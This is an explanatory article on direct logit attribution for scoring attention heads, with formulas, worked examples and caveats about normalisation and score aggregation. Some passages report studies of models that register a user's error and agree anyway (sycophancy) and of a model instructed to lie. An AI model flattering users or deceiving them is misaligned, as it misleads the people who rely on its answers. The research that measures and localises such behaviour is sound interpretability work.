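# Direct logit attribution as a score for attention heads, and the overlap of top-ranked heads as evidence of a shared circuit

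## Attention heads, logits and circuits

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much one part of a language model adds directly to the score of a possible next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. Researchers apply DLA mostly to attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) that carry information from one place in a text to another. DLA gives each head a number, and a model can have anywhere from about a hundred heads to several thousand, depending on its size.

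Some studies use direct logit attribution to score every attention head for one behaviour, then again for another, and treat a large overlap between the top-ranked heads as evidence that the model uses the same circuit for both. The strength of this evidence depends on what a head's score measures and what it misses, both of which follow from how a transformer turns text into a prediction.

### From a token to a logit

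A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in a text it predicts the next token. At the last position, for example, the model starts by looking up a vector for the token there. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers never overwrite the stream, a later layer can remove what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some heads do this.

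Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. By convention, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

A head at position *i* computes a query from the residual stream at *i*, and a key from the stream at *i* and at every earlier position *j*. The better the query matches a key, the larger the attention weight $A_{i,j}$, and the weights for one query sum to one. The head also computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each of those positions, takes the weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$, and multiplies it by an output matrix. It adds the product, $W_O r_i$, called its write vector, to the residual stream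 at position *i*. Descriptions of a head as "reading" from or "writing" to the stream refer to these multiplications. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves.

Textbook accounts usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply that by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the products. It looks like bookkeeping, but without it nobody could speak of a single head's contribution. It means that the residual stream after the last layer is a plain sum (constant bias terms aside):

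$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads } h} w_h + \sum_{\text{layers } \ell} m_\ell$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $w_h$ the write vector of head *h* at this position, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$.

The final normalisation first brings the vector to a standard size. In GPT-2, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by a measure of their spread and applies a learned rescaling. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then turns the normalised vector into logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities.

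A logit almost splits into one part per head, because a dot product distributes over a sum. The split isn't exact because the divisor in the normalisation depends on the entire residual stream, so changing one head's output rescales the contribution of every other head. Direct logit attribution avoids this by holding the divisor fixed.

### The logit difference

A single logit is hard to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of one chosen answer minus that of another. It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers.

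The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

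Those figures overstate the model's performance. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because its criterion is stricter than Mary scoring higher than John. A logit difference ignores all other candidate words. It also cancels any equal increase in both names' logits, so a head that only makes "some name" more likely scores zero. This is convenient for studying how the model picks between Mary and John, but it would hide why the model produces a name at all.

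### Circuits and how to test them

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms in its computation, such as heads and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in the model. It includes only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, because most of its heads matter at only one position.

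The core of the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last position. There it changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that they attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy into the output.

Claims like this need to be tested by intervening on a running model. Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output, either with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar without repeating a name.

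In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, replaces a component's output in one run with the same component's output from the other, and recomputes everything downstream. The change in the logit difference shows how much of the contrast between the prompts passes through that component.

Path patching does the same, but only along chosen routes. To isolate the route from one head to the logits, Wang and colleagues replaced that head's output with its output from the other prompt, froze all the other heads at their original values, and let the MLPs recompute.

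A circuit can also be tested as a whole by checking whether it performs the task alone, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues also set a harder standard, completeness, under which removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to each. The circuit did worse on this test. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference. This circuit, one of the most closely studied in the field, is therefore a good working account of the behaviour but leaves out part of the mechanism.

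### Direct and total effect

A head can change the output directly and indirectly. The direct effect comes from its write vector, which is part of the final sum that the unembedding matrix acts on. Later components also read that vector, and the resulting change in what they write is the indirect effect. The total effect includes both.

Suppose head A, in an early layer, directly adds 0.1 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output, attends to Mary as a result, and adds 2.0. Without A's output, B would split its attention evenly between the names and add nothing. Removing A therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.1, of which only 0.1 is A's direct effect. DLA scores A at 0.1 and B at 2.0. Both scores are correct measures of direct effect, but someone who used them to rank the heads by importance would discard A, even though the whole behaviour depends on it.

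The S-Inhibition Heads are a real example of head A. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) were not among them. But when the researchers replaced those four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and let the rest of the model recompute, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so John's logit now exceeded Mary's by about as much as Mary's had exceeded John's.

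The gap is even wider for the Duplicate Token Heads. They write to the residual stream at the second "John", several tokens before the end, but the model computes the logits for the next word only from the residual stream at the last position. What these heads write can affect those logits only if a later head moves it to the last position, so its direct effect on the answer is exactly zero.

Direct logit attribution can also overstate how much the output depends on a head. Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated all three Name Movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead.

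Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs when they patch the path from a head to the logits, so what they call the "direct effect" includes the MLPs' response to the head's output. DLA counts only the head's output itself. When comparing studies, the two measures can therefore differ for the same head without either being wrong.

### Where direct logit attribution came from

Elhage and colleagues, a team mostly at Anthropic, wanted to work out a toy transformer's algorithms from its weights, not to rank its heads. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, and their equations left out normalisation. Their main method was to multiply out the layers, which expresses the logits as a sum over paths through the model. One path runs from the token's embedding straight to the unembedding matrix. Others pass through a single head, and in a two-layer model some pass through a head in each layer.

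Direct logit attribution (DLA) expresses a logit as a sum of contributions from components, without separating the paths that lead to each component. It credits each contribution to the last component that wrote it, so the contribution of a path through two heads counts entirely toward the second. This makes DLA practical for full-sized models with MLPs, which have too many paths to treat separately.

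Wang and colleagues then took the dot product of a head's output with the unembedding vector of a name, and called it a logit score. They used it to test their hypothesis that the Name Mover heads copy whatever they attend to. Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the further it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They acknowledge in a footnote that the final layer norm leaves these dot products wrongly scaled, and add that attempts to correct for it were complicated and gave similar plots. The score was supporting evidence, since path patching had already found the heads.

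### Two behaviours and the same heads

It is harder to tell whether the same heads produce two different behaviours. Comparing the top-scoring heads for each behaviour is a natural first step, but a head can score highly for both while doing different work in each. Induction heads are an example. Elhage and colleagues had described them as heads that continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the logit of B. Wang and colleagues found heads of this type in the indirect object circuit, where their output points to the position where John's name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. Saying that two behaviours share a circuit, meaning that the same heads do the same work in both, is therefore a stronger claim than saying that their top-scoring heads overlap.

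The fullest recent attempt to establish a shared circuit concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. When a model confirms a user's wrong answer to a trivia question, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have registered the error internally and agreed anyway. The reply is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Manav Pandey, 2026) attempts this with twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from five labs, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

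When a model judges an isolated claim true or false, some heads carry a signal that the claim is wrong. If the same heads carry the same signal while a user presses for agreement, then the model has registered the error and the failure occurs later in its computation. Pandey concludes that this is what happens, based on a large overlap between the top heads for sycophancy and for lying, together with a series of interventions. The argument requires both the heads and the signal to match. If the heads were the same but the signal differed, the overlap would show only that the two behaviours use the same components.

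Pandey is the sole author. Versions of the preprint date from April and May 2026, and the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the study without marking it as a main-conference or workshop paper. If it is a workshop paper, it probably went through lighter review.

Pandey's ranking also differs from DLA in that it orders heads by how far their average write vector moves between prompts with a wrong answer and prompts with a right one, regardless of how that movement affects any logit. This difference affects everything based on the ranking. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for heads to pass information to later layers. A head can write a long vector in those dimensions with almost no direct effect on the logits.

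## Scoring one head on one prompt

To score a head on one prompt, a researcher runs the model once, takes the vector that the head wrote at the last position, and calculates how much that vector raises one answer's logit relative to another's. The vector and the divisor of the final normalisation come from the run. The calculation also uses a learned gain and the unembedding rows of the two answer tokens, which are fixed weights of the model.

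### The formula

At the last position *i*, head *h* writes $w_h = W_O^{h} \sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j$, where $W_O^{h}$ is its output matrix. GPT-2 normalises the final residual stream $x$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries of $x$ and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The gain $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the unembedding rows of two answer tokens, such as "Mary" and "John", the logit difference is

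$$\Delta = (u_a - u_b)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, d \cdot (x - \bar{x}) + (u_a - u_b)\cdot\beta, \qquad d = \gamma \odot (u_a - u_b)$$

The vector $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two answers, and it is the same for every head. The score of head *h* is its share of the middle term:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, d \cdot (w_h - \bar{w}_h)$$

A positive score means that the head pushed towards answer *a*, a negative score that it pushed towards *b*. The same formula scores the output $m_\ell$ of each MLP and the starting vector $x_0$, and together they give

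$$\Delta = \sum_h \mathrm{DLA}_h + \sum_\ell \mathrm{DLA}_{m_\ell} + \mathrm{DLA}_{x_0} + \text{bias terms}$$

The bias terms come from $\beta$ and from the constant vectors that the attention layers add. Researchers can easily check their code by adding up all the terms. If the total differs from the model's logit difference by more than rounding error, something is missing or has the wrong scale.

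Subtracting the mean preserves the sum, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Dividing by $\sigma$ would not, so DLA holds $\sigma$ at its value from this run. Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting a mean or adding an offset. For these models, $\bar{x}$, $\bar{w}_h$ and $\beta$ drop out and the rest is unchanged.

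An MLP's term in the sum can be split further, because its output is a sum of one vector per neuron. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They had already used activation patching to pick out two heads in layer 24. Using path patching, they then found that one head was the main input to a layer 30 neuron that raises the " Yes" logit, and the other was the main input to a layer 31 neuron that raises the " No" logit.

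### A worked example

A toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream, two heads, one MLP and the simpler normalisation. The unembedding row for "Mary" is (2, 0) and the row for "John" is (0, 1), so their difference is (2, −1). Multiplying this elementwise by the gain, (1, 2), gives the direction $d$ = (2, −2).

Head A gives three quarters of its attention to "Mary", where the value vector is (4, 0), and one quarter to "John", where it is (0, 4). The weighted average is (3, 1). If the head's output matrix doubles the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, head A writes (6, 1) to the residual stream. Adding the other components' outputs gives a final residual stream of (7, 1), whose root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$.

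| Component | Vector it adds | Dot product with *d* | Contribution (divided by 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (6, 1) | 10 | 2.0 |
| Head B | (−2, 1) | −6 | −1.2 |
| MLP | (2, −2) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 12 | 2.4 |

The model's forward pass gives the same answer. Normalising (7, 1) gives (1.4, 0.2), applying the gain gives (1.4, 0.4), and the logits are 2.8 for "Mary" and 0.4 for "John", a difference of 2.4.

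If we now remove head A, leave the other vectors unchanged and recompute the divisor, the stream becomes (1, 0) and its root mean square is about 0.71. The logit difference rises to 2.83, even though A had the largest positive score. Head A's output favoured "Mary", but it also made the whole vector longer, so the normalisation shrank the other components' contributions. If we remove each of the four components in turn this way, the changes add up to about 0.14, far below 2.4.

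The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 144 heads, a single head usually changes the divisor much less. But the example does show that DLA divides up the logit difference the model actually produced, rather than predicting what the model would have produced without the head.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) extended DLA to split a head's score among the source tokens it attends to. Because the write vector is a weighted sum over positions, each position *j* has its own term, $\frac{1}{\sigma} A_{i,j}\, d \cdot W_O^{h} v_j$ (with the mean subtracted where the model does so). In the example, head A's score of 2.0 is the sum of 2.4 from "Mary" and −0.4 from "John". Some heads' outputs combined two separate updates from different tokens, and Chughtai and colleagues used the split to distinguish these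 updates, which a single total per head would have hidden.

By the middle of the network, the residual stream at "Mary" already holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words, so the "Mary" term in the split measures the contribution from that position, not strictly from the word. Like the total, the term also doesn't measure the contribution of whatever made the head attend to "Mary".

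### When the formula leaves out the normalisation

Published versions of the formula often omit normalisation. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) normalise the residual stream when they project it onto the vocabulary at each layer, but their formula for a single head multiplies the head's output directly by the unembedding matrix. Bhardia and colleagues write DLA the same way. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves out the normalisation for simplicity.

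On a single prompt, leaving out $\sigma$ multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the heads and their percentage shares don't change. However, the scores no longer add up to the logit difference, and an average over many prompts gives extra weight to those where $\sigma$ is large. Leaving out the gain is more serious because the gain scales some dimensions more than others, so omitting it can change the order of the heads.

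Whether the gain is missing depends on the software. Most of the studies discussed here use TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and changing a model's internal activations. Its older interface, HookedTransformer, folds the normalisation's learned weights into the matrices that follow, so multiplying by its $W_U$ already includes the gain. The interface that TransformerLens has recommended since version 3.0 keeps the model's published weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The same line of code can therefore return different scores in the two interfaces, so the description "we projected the head's output through the unembedding" is not quite enough on its own for someone to reproduce a study.

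### Positive and negative heads in GPT-2 small

In the indirect-object task, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. Wang and colleagues explained the signs with a variant of the calculation that leaves out attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. For the three positive heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, against less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, they first flipped the sign of the output, and the name was then in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head.

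The negative heads attend to names as the positive heads do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, rather than copying the wrong name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's prediction and limits the training loss when a confident copy would be wrong. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook, walks readers through a replication of the indirect-object analysis.

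Ortu and colleagues report more detailed head scores on a different task. Each of their prompts contains a false statement, then repeats it without the last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small favoured the copied, counterfactual answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. They scored each head by its contribution to the counterfactual token's logit minus its contribution to the factual token's logit, so a positive score here means the head supports the false answer.

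Layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing. In later layers, a few heads accounted for most of the contributions. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 supplied 75% of layer 7's large positive contribution, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 supplied 65% of layer 9's. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of the network's total negative contribution. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both of these heads, the share of prompts on which the model gave the factual answer fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

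Those percentages are shares of the negative scores alone, and the positive scores are larger in total. In the worked example, head B supplies 100% of the negative contribution, but the logit difference is still well above zero.

All five heads with large direct effects in the indirect-object task appear again here, with the same signs. This is less surprising than it looks, since both tasks compare a word that the model can copy from the prompt with one that it shouldn't or needn't copy. But the signs now mean the opposite for the right answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 hurt it in the indirect-object task by working against "Mary", and help it here by working against "Google". The sign of a score shows which of the two chosen tokens a head favours, and whether that helps the model depends on the task.

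Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found the same concentration in a few heads of GPT-2 small. They also found that only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts used facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly without the false statement, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only such facts. The main result still held on a corrected set of 6,098 prompts.

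A subtler problem was that over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, where the product's name tends to contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". For less common subjects, such as entertainment and law, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the top-ranked heads were slightly different. An average score therefore describes a head on a particular set of prompts, which may be less varied than its size suggests.

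The pattern was also much weaker in a bigger and newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head, L27H20, stood out for the counterfactual answer, while support for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or amplifying the two strongest factual heads, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the work is spread over more heads in Llama or whether projecting onto the vocabulary misses the specialised heads. Both could be true. The direct contributions still add up, but a specialised head that acts through later layers would score low.

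### One logit or a difference

A logit difference doesn't show which of the two logits a head changed. L10H7 and L11H10 could favour "Apple" by raising its logit or by lowering that of "Google", so Ortu and colleagues looked at each logit separately. The two heads contributed −1.13 and −1.05 to the logit of the counterfactual token, "Google", the lowest values of any heads in the network. Their contributions to the logit of the factual token, "Apple", were below average for their layers. The heads were therefore suppressing "Google" and doing little to raise "Apple". Both also attended mainly to the position of "Google", which is consistent with this interpretation.

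Researchers can remove whatever a head adds equally to every token from a single-logit score by comparing the token with the average over the whole vocabulary, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean row from $W_U$. The older TransformerLens interface does this by default when it centres the weights. The subtraction does not change logit differences, but it changes every single-logit score, which is another reason to report the settings.

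Some tasks have no obvious wrong token to compare with the correct one. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on the steps of Sudoku solutions, with 729 placement tokens, one for each of nine digits in each of 81 cells. They projected each head's output onto the placement tokens as a group. Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of digits still missing. Comparing one correct placement with one wrong one would probably not have revealed this pattern.

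### Which tokens stand for the answer

Names and companies are convenient answers because each is one token. Ortu and colleagues dropped every fact whose answer needed more than one. Longer answers can share a first token. If both answers begin with "New", every head's contribution to the logit difference at that position is zero.

Free-text answers are harder to score because a model can agree or disagree in many ways. Pandey tests sycophancy with prompts of the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where *q* is a trivia question and *w* a wrong answer. A model can agree with "Yes", "Correct", "You're right" or "Absolutely", but a logit difference between two tokens covers only one way to agree and one way to disagree. When Pandey projected the direction common to sycophancy and lying onto Gemma's vocabulary, one end favoured "yup", "yep", "agreed", "yes" and the Spanish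 "si", and the other favoured "neither", "none" and "nothing". In Qwen, many of the corresponding words were Chinese. A score based only on "Yes" and "No" would miss many of these words.

A better choice is to replace $u_a - u_b$ with the average unembedding row of several agreeing tokens minus the average for several disagreeing ones. The calculation stays linear, so the contributions still add up. Comparing the total *probability* of agreeing words with that of disagreeing words would be closer to what people care about, but the softmax is nonlinear, so the result could no longer be split into an exact sum over heads.

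The alternative is to restrict the reply, as Bhardia and colleagues do by ending each prompt with "Answer:" and comparing the logits of " Yes" and " No". The leading spaces matter because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with different rows in $W_U$. After "Answer:" a model normally produces the version with the space, while a chat model at the start of its turn more often produces the one without. All six models in the study gave the correct token the higher logit on at least 98% of 1,000 questions, so the comparison at least reflects the models' ability to answer correctly.

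Changing the prompt's format also changes the model's behaviour. Dotsinski and colleagues turned the iPhone prompt into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). Among the cases where GPT-2 small gave either the factual or the counterfactual answer, the factual share rose from about 5% to 50%. They then multiplied the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the counterfactual answer by five. The counterfactual answer nearly vanished, but in over 1,300 of 4,329 prompts the model's top token was neither answer. Under the logit difference, these prompts would count as wins for the factual answer, so it helps to record how often the model's top token is one of the two being compared.

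### Which position

DLA has to use the position just before the answer, which in plain text is the last token of the prompt. Kniazev and Fijalkow used a marker that ends the list of Sudoku clues, which gave them the same well-defined position in all 6,400 puzzles they analyzed.

Chat models complicate this because a chat template wraps the user's message in special tokens and then adds more tokens to open the model's turn. If the researcher includes those opening tokens, the last prompt token is part of the template, often a line break, and the next token is the first word of the reply. If the researcher leaves them out, the model is predicting how the user's message ends or which template token comes next. The formula will still produce a normal-looking score for "Yes" minus "No" there.

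Whitespace can shift the position in a way that is harder to notice. If the template ends in a line break and the researcher adds the start of a reply that begins with another, some tokenisers merge the two into one token. A researcher who tokenises the pieces separately and adds up their lengths will then be one position off. Pandey found that such merging silently moved the measurement position in chat models, and avoided the problem by working out the position from the final token sequence. Batching can cause a similar error because software pads shorter prompts to a common length. If the padding comes at the end, the last token in a shorter prompt's row is padding. The simplest check is to print the token at the chosen position for a few prompts and look at what the model predicts next.

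### Models that normalise the attention output

Everything so far assumes that a head's write vector enters the residual stream unchanged. In Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 it doesn't. These models sum the outputs of a layer's heads, normalise the sum, and only then add it to the stream. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma2_provider*, the documentation of one implementation of Gemma 2, lists a linear layer "with an additional Post-LN" for this purpose. (The name is confusing, because "post-LN" also describes the original transformer of 2017, which normalised the whole residual stream after each addition. Gemma normalises only the new part.)

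The raw vector $w_h$ is then no longer the head's contribution. If $\rho_\ell$ is the root mean square of the summed output of all heads in layer $\ell$, and $\gamma_\ell$ is the gain of the extra normalisation, the score becomes

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, d \cdot \left(\gamma_\ell \odot \frac{w_h}{\rho_\ell}\right)$$

With both $\sigma$ and $\rho_\ell$ held at their values from the run, the contributions add up again, but $\rho_\ell$ is different in every layer. Suppose the heads in one layer all write vectors 100 times as long as those in another. Before the extra normalisation, the heads with longer vectors dominate any ranking. Afterwards, the two layers add vectors of comparable size, depending on their gains. A ranking based on raw outputs can therefore be badly wrong when it compares heads across layers.

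Pandey's panel includes three Gemma 2 models, but the formula used there omits the extra normalisation. It ranks heads by the length of a vector, not by logits, and includes nothing after the output matrix $W_O$. In a further model, Gemma-3-27B, the layer-0 heads had output norms about 100 times those of other layers and dominated the ranking. Pandey calls this an architectural artefact and leaves the model out of the head-by-head analysis. The missing normalisation is a likely explanation, since it would shrink such large outputs before they reached the residual stream. If so, the rankings for the three Gemma 2 models may be distorted in the same way, though less severely. Recomputing them with $\gamma_\ell$ and $\rho_\ell$ would show whether they are.

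### Soft-capping

Gemma 2 also limits the size of its logits. Soft-capping replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, which barely changes small values and keeps large ones between $-c$ and $c$. Hugging Face's Gemma 2 documentation gives a default $c$ of 30 for the final logits. The cap never changes which of two tokens has the higher logit, but it shrinks the difference between them. With $c = 30$, logits of 20 and 15 become about 17.5 and 13.9, so their difference falls from 5 to 3.6. Logits of 25 and 20 also differ by 5, but only by 3.0 after capping.

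No fixed set of head scores can add up to the capped difference in general, because the same contribution changes the capped logits less when the logits are already large. The sum is exact before the cap, so researchers can apply DLA to the uncapped logits and compare the total with the uncapped difference. In Gemma 2, a DLA score is therefore on a different scale from a patching effect measured on the model's final output.

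Gemma 2 applies a second cap, 50 by default, to the attention scores before they become weights. This cap changes where a head attends, but it needs no correction because DLA starts from the attention weights the model actually used. Gemma 3 dropped both caps but kept the normalisation after attention, so only the extra scale $\rho_\ell$ needs correcting for.

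## Combining positive and negative prompts into one grid

Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads, so scoring every head on 200 positive and 200 negative prompts produces 83,200 scores. To rank the heads, researchers reduce these to one score per head and arrange the results in an importance grid, a table of layers by heads. They can combine the scores in several ways, and the choice of method alone can change which head ranks first.

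### Five scores for the same head

Let $s_h(x)$ be the DLA of head *h* on prompt *x*. A bar denotes an average over prompts, and a superscript plus or minus denotes the positive or negative set. For example, $\bar{s}_h^+$ is the head's average DLA on the positive prompts, and $\bar{w}_h^-$ is its average write vector on the negative prompts.

| Score | Formula | A head scores high if it |
|---|---|---|
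| Mean DLA | $\frac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_h^+ + \bar{s}_h^-)$ | favours the first answer on most prompts |
| Signed difference | $\bar{s}_h^+ - \bar{s}_h^-$ | favours the first answer more on positive prompts |
| Absolute difference | $\lvert\bar{s}_h^+ - \bar{s}_h^-\rvert$ | pushes differently in the two sets, in either direction |
| Mean absolute DLA | average of $\lvert s_h(x)\rvert$ over all prompts | pushes hard, whichever way and in whichever set |
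| Write-norm | $\lVert\bar{w}_h^+ - \bar{w}_h^-\rVert$ | writes a different average vector in each set |

A toy case shows how far these can disagree. A user asks the model to confirm a proposed answer, which is wrong in the positive prompt and right in the negative prompt. The residual stream has two dimensions, the normalisation scale is 1, and the logit direction *d* that separates "Yes" from "No" is (1, 0). A head's DLA is then the first entry of its write vector.

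| Head | Positive write | Negative write | Mean DLA | Signed difference | Absolute difference | Mean absolute DLA | Write-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The absolute difference ranks D first because D pushes towards "No" when the user is wrong and towards "Yes" when the user is right. Mean absolute DLA ranks C first. C pushes towards "Yes" by the same amount every time, which affects the reply but can't explain why the model treats the two prompts differently. Write-norm ranks B first, although B has no direct effect on the answer. The signed difference, sorted from highest to lowest, puts A first and D last.

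D does exactly what an honest model requires, but its mean DLA is zero, so the mean would be a bad summary of it. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied Sudoku heads that behave much like D, suppressing digits already present and promoting missing ones. They saw this because they split their examples by whether the digit was present, and only then averaged. They then replaced the outputs of three such heads with the heads' average outputs over other puzzles. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the part of the board that each head covered, and fell slightly in a comparable part that it didn't cover.

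Averaging can also hide variation within one set. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Head L19H24 consistently mattered only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some of the baseball players. If the three sports are equally common, a head that adds 3 to the logit difference for one sport and nothing for the others has the same mean as a head that adds 1 every time. Taking absolute values doesn't help, since both heads still average 1, so the researcher has to break the grid down by group.

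### Which answer counts as positive

The toy case measures "Yes" minus "No" on both prompts. Many studies instead measure the correct answer minus the incorrect one, and here the correct reply is "No" on the positive prompt and "Yes" on the negative one. With that convention, D scores +1 on both prompts, so its difference drops to zero and its mean rises to 1. C scores −2 and +2 and replaces D as the head with the largest absolute difference, even though the model has not changed.

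When the two sets are the same size, the mean DLA under one convention equals −1/2 times the signed difference under the other. Both conventions therefore give the same information, but a reader who sees only the words "difference in DLA" can't tell which heads score highest in the grid.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used the correct-minus-incorrect convention to compare a model told to be honest with the same model told to lie. They scored the whole attention output of each layer rather than single heads. Layers before 40 contributed little or nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of the total. They interpreted this to mean that the later layers mostly write out a reply that has already been determined, so researchers looking for where the model represents the truth should look in earlier layers. A grid of DLA differences is also biased towards late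 heads, because it measures only direct contributions to the answer.

### The signed difference as a patching experiment

The signed difference has a causal meaning that the other four scores lack. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a negative prompt and, in the final sum only, replaces head *h*'s write vector with the one from the matching positive prompt. Every other component keeps its original output, and so does the final normalisation scale. This is path patching along the direct route from the head to the logits. It changes the logit difference by

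$$\frac{1}{\sigma^-}\, d\cdot(w_h^+ - w_h^-)$$

The difference in DLA for the same pair is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^+}\, d\cdot w_h^+ - \frac{1}{\sigma^-}\, d\cdot w_h^-$$

If the two scales are equal, so are the two expressions, and averaging over pairs gives the signed difference from the table. If the scales differ, a head's DLA can change even when its output doesn't. For example, head C writes (2, 0) on both prompts, but with $\sigma^+ = 1$ and $\sigma^- = 2$ its DLA is 2 on the positive prompt and 1 on the negative prompt. The signed difference is 1 and the patching effect is 0. The patching effect is the better measure here, because only the rest of the residual stream changed. Using one average scale for both sets of prompts removes the discrepancy.

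When all prompts share a scale and direction, you can also pair any positive prompt with any negative one without changing the average difference, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing prompts about the same question still narrows the error bars, because those prompts share much of their variation.

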